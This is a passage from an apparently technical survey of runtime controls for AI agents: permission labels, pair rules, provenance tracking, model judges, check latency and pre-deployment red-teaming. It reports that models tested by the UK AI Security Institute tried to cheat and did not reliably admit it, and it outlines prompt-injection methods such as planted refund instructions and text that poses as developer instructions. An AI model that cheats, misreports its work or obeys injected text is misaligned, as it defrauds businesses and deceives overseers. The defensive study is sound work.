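These percentages mostly reflect how the 16 policies are spread across the four labels. They don't measure how many attacks the check would stop or how many honest tasks it would prevent. Schneider and colleagues point out that in clearance mode, 91 of the 95 refused pairs fail because their labels differ. The higher rate for triples also follows from the spread of labels, since the counts imply that every refused triple contains a refused pair. Three tools can conflict even when no two of them do, for instance if each pair shares a network zone but no zone is common to all three, although this never happened in this catalogue.

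The email policy is incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent that reads an internal help page and then answers a customer by email couldn't start its session. Schneider and colleagues accept that the check limits what agents can do, and they suggest splitting long workflows into smaller groups of tools. The software then has to pass the label on with the data, or one session can read the supplier prices and hand a summary to a second session whose label is still Public.

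The evidence for the runtime part consists of three worked scenarios, and it isn't clear that the two parts of the design work together. All three scenarios combine file or database tools, which are rated Confidential in the catalogue, with tools that send data out. Under the paper's rules, the check at the start would have refused all of them, including the harmless one. The three runtime conditions, as the paper lists them, test only the prohibition flag, so if the owner of a Confidential file forgot to set the flag, the agent might still be able to send the file.

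A session label also doesn't record whose data the agent has read. If the retailer labels order records Confidential because they contain addresses, an agent that has looked up the kettle order can no longer email the customer to say when the replacement will arrive. The label therefore works best for data that should never leave the company, such as the supplier prices. For customers' own data, the rule has to compare the record's owner with the message's recipient.

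### Rules against holding two permissions together

A simpler defence against the leak is to forbid an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions together, such as reading the database and sending external email. This rule needs no labels on individual files, but the hard part is deciding when to apply it.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested three such rules on 600 tasks from a made-up company with six departments. Each rule removes one permission of a forbidden pair, except in departments whose written duties need both. One removes web requests from any agent that can also read uploaded files. When Noyan applied the rules in advance to everything a department's agents might ever need, three departments lost permissions:

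| Department | Permissions removed, weighted by risk | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |

All 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests, and none needed uploaded files. But every department's agents could read uploaded files as a basic ability, so the rule barred them all from making web requests. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair.

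One solution is to narrow the permissions to the task first. Noyan trained a small language model to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions it needs. With this classifier in place, the pair rules never fired. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, more than the 10% Noyan had set in advance as the most a company could accept. An attacker may also be able to influence the task description, so the architecture keeps the pair rules as a backstop.

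The alternative is to wait until a task has used one permission and then refuse the other. Noyan recommends this for the pair rules but did not test it. In theory, it would have spared 56 of the 57 tasks. It can still refuse harmless calls if the rule ignores the order of the calls. An agent that emails a customer and then reads the database has leaked nothing through that email, but such a rule would refuse the read. A session label would allow both calls, because the label is still low when the agent sends the email.

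*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that grants permissions one at a time as the agent requests them, and refuses a new one if the session already holds a permission that excludes it. The system's analyser checks the rules before use. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, the analyser found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule prohibited holding both.

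### Where an argument came from

Labels and pair rules treat everything in a session alike. A finer method follows individual values. *Provenance* is the record of where a value in a tool call came from, such as the user or a document the agent retrieved. Consider an agent that can pay bills:

| User's request | Source of the recipient's account number | AgentCap's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay 120 dollars to account 3317" | The user | Allow |
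| "Summarise this letter" | The letter, which contains an instruction to pay | Refuse |
| "Pay 120 dollars to account 3317, as the letter says" | The user and the letter | Allow |
| "Pay the attached invoice" | The invoice only | Refuse |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have the policy author decide which sources to trust. Usually these are the user's request and certain fields that the company's own software fills in, while free text in documents and tool results is untrusted. AgentCap records the values that arrive through each source. It then refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted content. For the retailer, a rule in AgentCap's language might look like this:

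```
grant issue_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/refunds"
  intent: [refund_order]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [look_up_order]
  ttl: 60s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [order]
}
```

The last line protects the order number. A customer who types 5518 can get a refund on the kettle. The fraudster's order 7731 appears only in a gift message, which is free text, so AgentCap refuses the refund even if the amount and date are acceptable. If all the checks pass, AgentCap issues a signed token valid for 60 seconds and one call, and a gateway verifies the token before the refund runs. The "intent" line adds less protection because the model declares the intent.

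The fourth row of the payment table shows the main weakness. People often ask an agent to act on a document, and the document is then the only source of the value. The policy author can mark the invoice's account field as trusted, but then a forged invoice will also pass. Provenance also doesn't establish what the user meant by a value. If a user writes that her old landlord's account was 4402 and that the rent now goes to 3317, an injected instruction to pay 4402 passes because the number appears in her request. When the customer is the attacker, the false claim comes from the source that the policy trusts.

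Whoever writes the policy also has to find every argument worth protecting. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report fewer successful attacks in every setting they tested, but they trace some of the remaining attacks to arguments the policy didn't bind and to fields nobody had labelled.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which can turn a false alarm into a longer interruption. The score starts at 0.8. Every refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and every normal result closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.27, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's permissions. The refund rule above requires a score of 0.8, a threshold taken from the paper's sample banking policy. A single refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal results before it could pay another refund. Someone who can plant text that triggers refusals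 could disable the agent this way.

Deciding calls by the source of their data goes back at least to CaMeL, the system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL fixes the program's flow from trusted input, then restricts how untrusted data can move through it. A document containing injected instructions can therefore supply a value but can't add a step. CaMeL is stricter than AgentCap, which lets the model choose each step as it goes.

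This strictness may greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent can finish. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It finished between 18% and 31% of the tasks that contained no attack, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 88% for an agent with no defence. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, it finished none with any of the four models. AgentDyn tasks often require the agent to find out from a document or web page what to act on, which is difficult with a fixed plan. But the figures come from the developers of a competing system, and the zero scores could partly reflect how they adapted CaMeL.

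### A language model as the judge

All these methods need someone to state in advance which labels, pairs or sources matter. Some policies are hard to express that way, such as the airline's rule that its agent should offer compensation only when a passenger asks for it. A second language model can check whether the passenger's message contains such a request.

Google's semantic governance policies use a model in this way. They were in preview in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. A gateway intercepts the agent's model's response and sends each proposed call to the judge. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the judge also reads the user's current request, the chat history, the list of tools and the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. It applies two tests,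 and a call has to pass both:

- **User intent.** The call must match what the user asked for. If the user asks for a summary of her calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the judge refuses. This test is on by default, and administrators can turn it off.
- **Company rules.** The call must comply with every rule that applies to the agent or the tool. One sample rule bars automatic refunds above 75 dollars, so the judge refuses a refund of 89 dollars.

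Pogorelec describes a finance agent whose only rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to addresses inside the company. An email to the controller passes, and one to an outside investor fails. In the third case, a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the call fails the intent test because the user never asked for it. To block the call with a rule, the rule's author would have had to anticipate the case.

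The judge might also catch a split refund. If the model divides the 89 dollars into refunds of 45 and 44, the judge could detect from the chat history that both belong to one order. It could also apply the rule literally and approve each, since neither is above 75 dollars. Google's developers warn that verdicts may vary because the judge is probabilistic, and they recommend a dry run before enforcement. A running total is better than a judge for enforcing a limit on money.

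Pogorelec quotes other caveats from Google. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so any other fact a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, has to be in the instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the old one. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. A developer who later turns streaming on to make the chat feel faster could switch off the check without noticing.

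The intent test is weakest when the user's request is vague. In one of Google's examples, a user tells an agent to read his new emails each morning and "process what you can". A stranger then emails to ask for a copy of every incoming email. Google presents this as an attack for the judge to stop, and the judge probably would, because the stranger's request is so suspicious. If someone instead emailed to ask the agent to send one attachment to a new address, the call would be harder to judge, because handling such requests is arguably what the user wanted.

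A judge that reads the conversation may also read the attacker's text, which could include an argument addressed to the judge. Google Cloud says the judge compares calls with the trusted user's intent, but the judge has to keep that intent separate from everything else it reads, and the agent's own model may have just failed to do this. The extra model call also causes delay.

### A model that only fills in a form

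ActGov, the system from Zhang and colleagues, uses a model to interpret text but fixed rules to make the decision. For each call, ActGov fills in a form in which every field has a short list of possible values. Software computes some fields directly, such as whether the task may use this tool. A model fills in the fields that require reading text, such as whether the recipient came from the user or from untrusted content. The software then derives the remaining fields from these by simple logic.

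Each decision then depends only on the rules and the form. Some rules limit each task to the tools and resources it needs. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out in response to injected content. A third group requires an extra step, such as user approval, when the source of an argument is uncertain.

Because the form has a finite number of possible contents, a solver can check the rules against stated security requirements before they are used. This is also possible for Cedar, but these rules can cover meaning and history as well. An injected message that fools the model can change only an answer on the form, for instance from "untrusted" to "user". That may still be enough to get a payment through, and the proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only when the form is filled in correctly.

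A model has an advantage over AgentCap's matching of values because it can connect a reworded reference, such as "my landlord", to an entry in the user's contacts. But provenance then becomes another judgement that a model can get wrong.

ActGov's weak point in testing was unfamiliar tasks. A language model drafts its rules from sample tasks and attacks, and people review them. With rules from AgentDyn's own samples, an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-pro finished 60.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without any defence. With rules from AgentDojo, it finished only 10.0%. When rules from AgentDyn were used on AgentDojo, the rate fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either exchange, but an agent that does so little gives attackers few openings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to putting security first. A retailer that connects new tools every month would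 have to extend the rules each time.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three judges on the same facts: a set of logical rules, ordinary program code with hand-written conditions, and the open model gpt-oss-120b with the policy in its prompt. The 20 test scenarios were 12 single calls and 8 sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. All three judges decided all 20 correctly.

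The tie gives little guidance on which to choose, because the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. They say the result mainly shows that the judges implement the policy as intended. The model also received structured facts instead of a raw conversation, so the test is closer to ActGov's form than to Google's judge. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules on combinations of calls and on unexpected effects, performance dropped substantially. For sequences of calls, writing down the dangerous combinations therefore seems to matter more than which kind of judge applies the rules.

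The judges did differ in a separate test, in which they decided whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. Given only the tools' descriptions, the logical rules and the program code each rejected five of the eight malicious tools, while the model rejected none and gave warnings for five. Given the fullest evidence, the logical rules and the model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, while the program code rejected all eight malicious tools but also five harmless ones. These differences are only suggestive because the test included so few tools.

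Ravindran and Deochake favour the logical rules because these always produce the same answer for the same input, and an auditor can see which rule caused it. They consider the model easier to adapt to new policies but harder to audit. Program code is familiar to developers, but they have to spell out every interaction between conditions themselves.

The retailer can combine fixed rules with a model judge. The rules decide first, using totals, labels and provenance, and only the calls that pass go to the judge, which can refuse them but can't overturn a refusal by the rules. A persuasive message to the judge could then remove at most one layer of protection. The 500-dollar total and the label on the supplier prices would still apply.

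## How much delay an inline check adds

Running the fixed rules before the model judge also saves time. A rule engine usually decides in well under a millisecond, while a judge can take seconds. The agent has to wait for either one because the check is *inline*, meaning the tool doesn't run until the decision arrives. Whether a customer notices the delay depends on where the decision point runs, how many calls the task needs, and how long the model and tools take anyway.

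### The parts of one check

For call *i*, the delay *cᵢ* is roughly

*cᵢ = interception + network + attribute lookup + rule evaluation + signing + logging*

For the kettle refund, the gateway intercepts the call, contacts the decision point over the network and fetches the order's owner and date. The engine evaluates the rules, the service signs the decision so that other software can verify it, and a log records the result. If a task has *n* calls and each waits for the one before, the total time is

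*T = Σᵢ (mᵢ + cᵢ + tᵢ)*

where *mᵢ* is the time the model takes to propose the call and *tᵢ* is the time the tool takes to run it. The checks add *Σᵢ cᵢ*, or *n* times the average check. *SARC* (2026), which describes a framework for building constraints into agents, gives a similar formula with three local checks in each step.

Some of this work can overlap. The gateway can look up the order and the customer at the same time, so it waits only for the slower lookup. Kaptein and colleagues suggest evaluating independent rules in parallel, although this saves little time if each rule takes microseconds. If the model proposes several unrelated calls at once, their checks can also overlap, unless they share a running total.

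A service can log a decision after returning it. Uchibeke's hosted service does this, taking about 9 ms to write the log entry. A crash before the entry is written could leave a paid refund with no record. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a median of 4.1 ms for a log write that reaches permanent storage, and under 0.01 ms for one initially held in memory. For refunds, a reliable record is worth the 4 ms delay.

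### Rule evaluation alone

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source language for permissions based on relationships such as "owner of" or "member of". One test application shared files and another hosted code. The small file-sharing test had 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders, and the large one had 50 of each. All times are in microseconds.

| Language | File sharing, median, small to large | File sharing, p99, small to large | Code hosting, median |
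|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4.0 to 5.0 | Under 10 throughout | About 11 |
| OpenFGA | 89 to 219 | 283 to 3,012 | 235 to 746 |
| Rego | 76 to 676 | 391 to 1,933 | Not stated, but rises similarly |

Each data point covers 100,000 random requests on one type of Amazon server. The rules and data were already in memory, and the timings exclude parsing the rules, fetching data from storage and handling web requests. The timings therefore measure only the rule evaluation term in the formula.

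Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego's, depending on the application. But some test conditions put OpenFGA and Rego at a disadvantage. The tests used OpenFGA's in-memory store, which its developers intend mainly for debugging and haven't optimised. Rego would have scaled much better if group memberships had been computed beforehand.

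Even the slowest figure in the table is about 3 ms, which nobody would notice next to the time a language model takes to respond. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose Cedar for an agent, and the ability to analyse its rules is a better one.

The number of rules can affect delay more than the policy language does. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes an engine that reads its rules in order. The only matching rule in its tests came last, so the engine had to read them all. The median delay rose from 0.06 ms with 10 rules to 3.1 ms with 1,000 and 17.2 ms with 5,000, where the p95 was 108 ms. Cedar can avoid much of this work by first selecting the rules whose scope could match the request. When Cutler and colleagues generated large numbers of individual permissions, this selection made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. Neither effect matters much for a retailer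 with a few dozen rules.

### The software around the engine

Uchibeke timed 1,000 requests in each of four configurations of the hosted Open Agent Passport service. The medians were 53 or 54 ms, and the p99 ranged from 71 to 77 ms. The approximate breakdown is:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Looking up the passport | 20 ms |
| Evaluating the policy | 15 ms |
| Signing the decision | 10 ms |
| Handling the web request | 8 ms |

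These times cover server processing but not the network trip between the customer's software and the service, so a retailer would wait longer than 53 ms.

The refund pack has three simple comparisons, so 15 ms seems long for evaluating it. The 10 ms for signing is also long, since *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 ms for a similar signature on ordinary hardware. Most of the 53 ms probably comes from running a hosted service rather than from making the decision.

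The passport's local mode doesn't use the network but was slower, with a median of 174 ms and a p99 of 358 ms. Uchibeke attributes this to the time spent starting a separate Python program and communicating with it. A program that stays running between checks should avoid most of that delay.

*Parallax* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small text classifier. Such classifiers typically need 10 to 50 ms, but this one took a median of 1.9 seconds, mainly because the software that runs it had to initialise. It is worth asking vendors how much of a quoted delay is start-up time.

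Other local checks are much faster. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average delay of 0.198 ms and a p95 of 0.745 ms, but the test had so few cases that the p95 is the slowest one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 ms for a gateway's own work, including two encrypted database writes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the decision point beside the agent to avoid a network trip for every check, and reports decisions in single-digit microseconds. A gateway on a separate machine in the same data centre adds only a short network trip and keeps the check out of reach of anyone who takes over the agent's machine.

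*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) gives a median of 6.8 ms for Open Policy Agent, the system that runs Rego. The full check, which also fetched context, tested the request for consistency and wrote a log entry, had a median of 12.4 ms and a p95 of 21.7 ms. These timings come from 10,000 simulated runs. The Open Policy Agent median is at least ten times Cutler and colleagues' medians for Rego on file sharing, but the rules and machines differed, so the gap is weak evidence about Rego's speed.

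AWS has advertised how many requests AgentCore's policy check can handle, but apparently not how much delay it adds. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* relays a claim of "thousands of requests per second". A retailer can measure the delay itself, since AWS reports the gateway's latency at the median, p90 and p99. That latency is measured until the response starts, so it may include the tool's own time. Comparing the same calls with and without rules attached would isolate the delay from the check.

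*ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026), an independent study by university researchers, connected two widely used databases to an external Cedar server. On a standard benchmark, one database lost less than 3.9% of its throughput and the other 1.3%. These figures don't show how long a single check takes, because the databases contact Cedar only when their own permissions refuse a request.

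### Model judges

A judge's delay depends heavily on how much text it generates. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a judge that returns a decision, a reason and, when it refers the decision to a person, a question for that person. In a test of 277 steps, this judge generated 78 tokens (short pieces of text) on average and took 1.57 seconds per step. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a safety classifier on the same type of graphics card, generated 3 tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The agent's own model, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* similarly reports that limiting one judge's output cut its time to about 0.3 seconds.

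In *Parallax*, a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 seconds at the 99th percentile. The judge in Ravindran and Deochake's comparison generated 586 tokens per decision. They don't report how long it took, but generating that many tokens would be slow on modest hardware.

*SARC* advises against calling a language model inside a check, because this doubles the delay of each step and makes the check as unpredictable as the model it is supposed to control. A small judge can add less delay, such as the one in *SAFETY SENTRY*, which added 42% to the model's time. The objection about unpredictability is harder to answer. *SARC* suggests training a fixed classifier or writing a rule in advance to reproduce the model's judgement.

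Another solution is to call the judge less often. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that settles most calls with fixed checks and sends only 3.1% of calls to a judge, which takes 1.2 seconds per call. An average run has two calls that need a decision, so judging both would add 2.4 seconds. Running the fixed checks first reduces the average added delay to 0.073 seconds per run. The few runs that reach the judge are still delayed by at least 1.2 seconds.

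*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows how the delay grows when a judge model runs more often. Its system checks the requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system. It called a model 7.8 times per task on average, and task time rose from 60 to 108 seconds, or about six seconds per call. Another system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and increased task time by 356%, while a system that used only rules added very little.

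### Forty calls in a row

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to reconcile a day's returns, which requires 40 sequential tool calls. At the 3.75 seconds per step measured for GPT-5.5, the model alone takes 150 seconds.

| Check | Delay per call | Delay over 40 calls | Compared with the model's 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's evaluation alone | 5 microseconds | 0.2 ms | About 0.0001% |
| Uchibeke's hosted service | 53 ms | 2.1 seconds | 1.4% |
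| Judge in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 seconds | 63 seconds | 42% |

The first two rows are only estimates because they multiply medians, which don't add up exactly as averages do. For the hosted service the error is small, since even 40 calls at its highest p99 would take 3.1 seconds. The missing network trips could matter more, adding another two seconds if each one took 50 ms.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that coding tasks took a median of 8.1 minutes. Model reasoning accounted for 40 to 45% of the total time, tools for 13 to 24%, and starting the software for most of the rest. In a task of that length, 2.1 seconds of checks would be about 0.4% of the total and 63 seconds of judging about 13%.

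Checks that monitor the operating system can also add little delay. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that one such system added 1.9% to the time taken to replay 68 agent actions with 32 rules loaded. The replay triggered no rules, so this figure doesn't include the time spent handling a violation.

A delay that seems small next to slow tools can be noticeable in a customer chat. *VIGIL* (2026) calls an overhead of about four seconds "effectively free" because a coding agent's typical commands take four to six seconds. An order lookup may take a fraction of a second, and a customer waiting for a reply would probably notice an extra four seconds. For the support agent, the useful measure is the number of seconds added to each reply, not the percentage added to a long task.

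### Slow calls in long tasks

By definition, 1% of calls are slower than the p99. If slow calls occur independently, the chance that a task with *n* calls has at least one is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

For 40 calls, this is 1 − 0.669, so about 33% of 40-call tasks include a delay that looks rare across single calls. To keep 99% of these tasks free of slow calls, the retailer would have to set its limit at the 99.975th percentile of single calls.

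How much this matters depends on how slow the slow calls are. A p99 call to the hosted passport service takes about 24 ms longer than a typical one, which is trivial, but a p99 call to the judge in *Parallax* takes 2.7 seconds longer. Slow calls also tend to come together, for example when many agents are busy at once, so fewer than a third of tasks would have a slow call, but some would have several.

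### Saving time by reusing old answers

Caching, or storing an answer and reusing it, can speed up checks. For rules that depend only on the agent, Kaptein and colleagues recommend a single evaluation when the task starts. This works for a rule that every agent must have a named owner. They also include a rule on permitted hours, but a task that starts at 16:58 may still be running after a 17:00 limit, when the stored answer is out of date.

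Caching whole decisions is riskier. Suppose the retailer suspends the support agent because someone is manipulating it, but the gateway caches each permission for five minutes. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make another 60 calls. If each were a 500-dollar refund and no limit on total refunds blocked them, the delay would cost the retailer 30,000 dollars. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this risk of remembering the results of earlier checks.

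The retailer can choose what to cache based on whether a value can change and what happens if it does. The date of an order doesn't change, so it is safe to store. The total already refunded on that order changes with every refund, so the gateway must read it each time. The agent's suspension status rarely changes, but a change matters a great deal. The gateway could keep that status in memory and have the registry send a message when it changes, with a short expiry time in case the message is lost.

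Caching data may also save little time. *Authenticated Workflows* gives 5 to 50 microseconds for fetching rules from memory and 50 to 300 microseconds from Redis, a fast data store. Saving a quarter of a millisecond doesn't justify risking a stale permission. Caching is worth considering mainly when a lookup crosses a slow network, as the 20 ms passport lookup might.

### Stopped work

An outage in a fail-closed check is also an outage for the agent. A decision service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the check also needs the order database and the login system, and each is down for just as long but at different times, the total is about 130 minutes. Kaptein and colleagues call for spare capacity, monitoring and timeouts that result in a refusal.

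If the retailer set the time limit at the hosted service's p99, about 77 ms, the gateway would refuse 1% of calls because the check took too long, and a third of the 40-call tasks would have at least one call refused this way. A limit of one or two seconds would avoid nearly all of these refusals and add a noticeable wait only when something is wrong.

If Yelisetty and colleagues' Cedar server fails, the database falls back on its own permissions, so people lose only the access that Cedar would have added. A retailer could copy this by giving the payment service a small fixed allowance, such as refunds of up to 20 dollars on the customer's own recent orders. The payment service would have to enforce that allowance itself.

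### Streaming, heavy traffic and people

Some delays don't appear in the timing of a single check. Chat software usually streams a reply, but it can't do so if a judge, such as Google's, needs the complete response first. If a reply takes eight seconds to write, the customer sees nothing for eight seconds plus the time the judge takes. Tools can also stream their results, and *SARC* notes that checking such a stream adds delay in proportion to the stream's length. AWS's latency figure covers only the time until the response begins, so it would miss any delay later in the stream.

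Requests queue when they arrive faster than the engine can check them. With 5,000 rules, the engine in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* handled about 31 requests a second when it processed them one at a time. A hundred agents that each make a call every five seconds would send 20 requests a second, which the engine could handle. Two hundred would send 40, and the queue would grow for as long as they kept working. Adding more copies of the engine solves this for rules that need no history. Rules that use running totals are harder to scale, because every copy needs the same up-to-date total before it can check a request.

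Uchibeke's benchmarks reached only about 1,000 simultaneous evaluations, and large companies may need more than 10,000 a second. Some services refuse excess requests instead of queuing them. AWS counts these refusals separately. A host should tell the model whether a call was refused because of excess load or because the rules forbid it, since the model should try again later only in the first case.

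People are slower than any of this software. Suppose 1% of calls need a supervisor, who takes ten minutes to answer. Over 40 calls, this adds an average of 0.01 × 40 × 600 = 240 seconds, nearly four times as long as running the judge in *SAFETY SENTRY* on every call. If the retailer's agents make 10,000 calls a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing 1% of them takes supervisors more than three hours a day. A judge that takes an extra second to write a clear question for the supervisor may therefore save time overall. A more precise rule, which sends fewer harmless refunds to the supervisor, would save more.

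## What adversarial testing before deployment can establish

Whether a check is worth its delay depends partly on how often the agent would propose a harmful call without it. The retailer can estimate this before release by attacking its own agent with the check switched off and a dummy payment system. One successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness. If no attack succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many attacks the testers tried and how good they were.

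### How a test campaign works

The testers first list the outcomes they want to rule out, in terms that software can verify after each run. "The agent must not be tricked" is too vague to verify. The retailer's list could include a refund on somebody else's order, supplier prices in a message to an outside address, and refunds on one order that total more than 500 dollars without a supervisor's approval. The last item uses a total because testers who looked only for single refunds above 500 dollars would record the run in which the model split the sofa refund into four as safe.

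Next, they build tasks and attacks. Researchers still use the layout of *AgentDojo* (2024), which began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text at an *injection point*, where outsiders' text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. In the retailer's version, a customer asks where her parcel is, the injection point is the gift message on her order, and the attacker's goal is a $480 refund on order 7731.

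AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal at all by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. Without this check, an agent with a broken refund tool would appear perfectly secure against attacks that need the tool, because they would all fail.

The attacks should cover several classes, including direct pressure from the customer and text hidden in data. Hidden text may pose as instructions from the developer, imitate the model's own reasoning, claim that a new session has started, or present the harmful action as a step needed to finish the user's task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also includes attacks whose goals are close to the agent's current work, such as marking an important email as read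 while the agent sorts the inbox. Such goals may be harder for an agent to recognise as attacks than unrelated ones.

The testers then run each case several times, because an attack can fail once and succeed the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, 50% or somewhat more of the repeated attacks succeeded. A single trial would often miss an attack that works half the time.

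Software should check what happened in a run, not what the agent reported. AgentDojo does this with fixed functions that check, for example, whether money moved. The retailer can do the same by reading the dummy payment system's ledger. A language model may still have to judge text outcomes, such as a false promise to a customer, and people should then check a sample of its verdicts.

Finally, the testers report benign task completion beside the attack success rate, because an agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model placed before tool execution, measures both on AgentDojo. Benign task completion also needs enough trials. If the agent finishes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so testers could easily miss a drop of five percentage points caused by a defence.

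Task completion can also mislead, because an agent may finish a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. In tests where models had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems, the cheating rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The retailer should therefore check how the agent finished a task as well as whether it did.

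### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the retailer runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If *p* is the true success rate and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no successful attacks, the bound is 1%. If the true success rate were above 1%, more than 95% of 300-trial campaigns would find at least one successful attack.

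An attacker who can try *k* times succeeds at least once with probability

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how many trials without a successful attack are needed to show that this risk is lower.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
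|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are the highest rates that remain plausible after a test in which every attack fails, and the true rate may be much lower. But a fraudster can open 100 chats with a retailer in an afternoon, and few retailers will run 30,000 trials. Even if all 45 attacks in Microsoft's small test had failed, the true rate could plausibly have been more than 6%.

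The calculation assumes independent trials, and test campaigns often break this assumption. Ten attacks run 30 times each make 300 trials but provide information about only ten attacks. Repeats add even less when testers set the model's *temperature*, which controls randomness in its output, to zero, because the same case will then usually produce much the same answer. This setting does make results easier to reproduce. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models on AgentDojo. Variations on one template can also all fail for the same reason.

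An average rate can also hide a weak spot. If the 300 trials cover ten forbidden outcomes equally, each outcome has only 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. It's better to calculate a bound for each outcome and run more trials where a failure would do the most harm. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### Two public competitions

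Competitions attract more, and more varied, attacks than most companies could produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attacks made an agent violate its policy, and every model failed repeatedly in every deployment.

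Attacks hidden in data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden text, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose which attacks to attempt, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that the retailer should spend more of its testing time on attacks hidden in gift messages than on customers trying to persuade the agent in chat.

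Success rates also depend on what the testers count as one attempt. The overall rate in the competition was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions, and one session could presumably contain several attempts. A reader comparing two reports should first check what each rate was divided by.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. One query per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result shows how readily known attacks transfer between models, not how often a new attack works.

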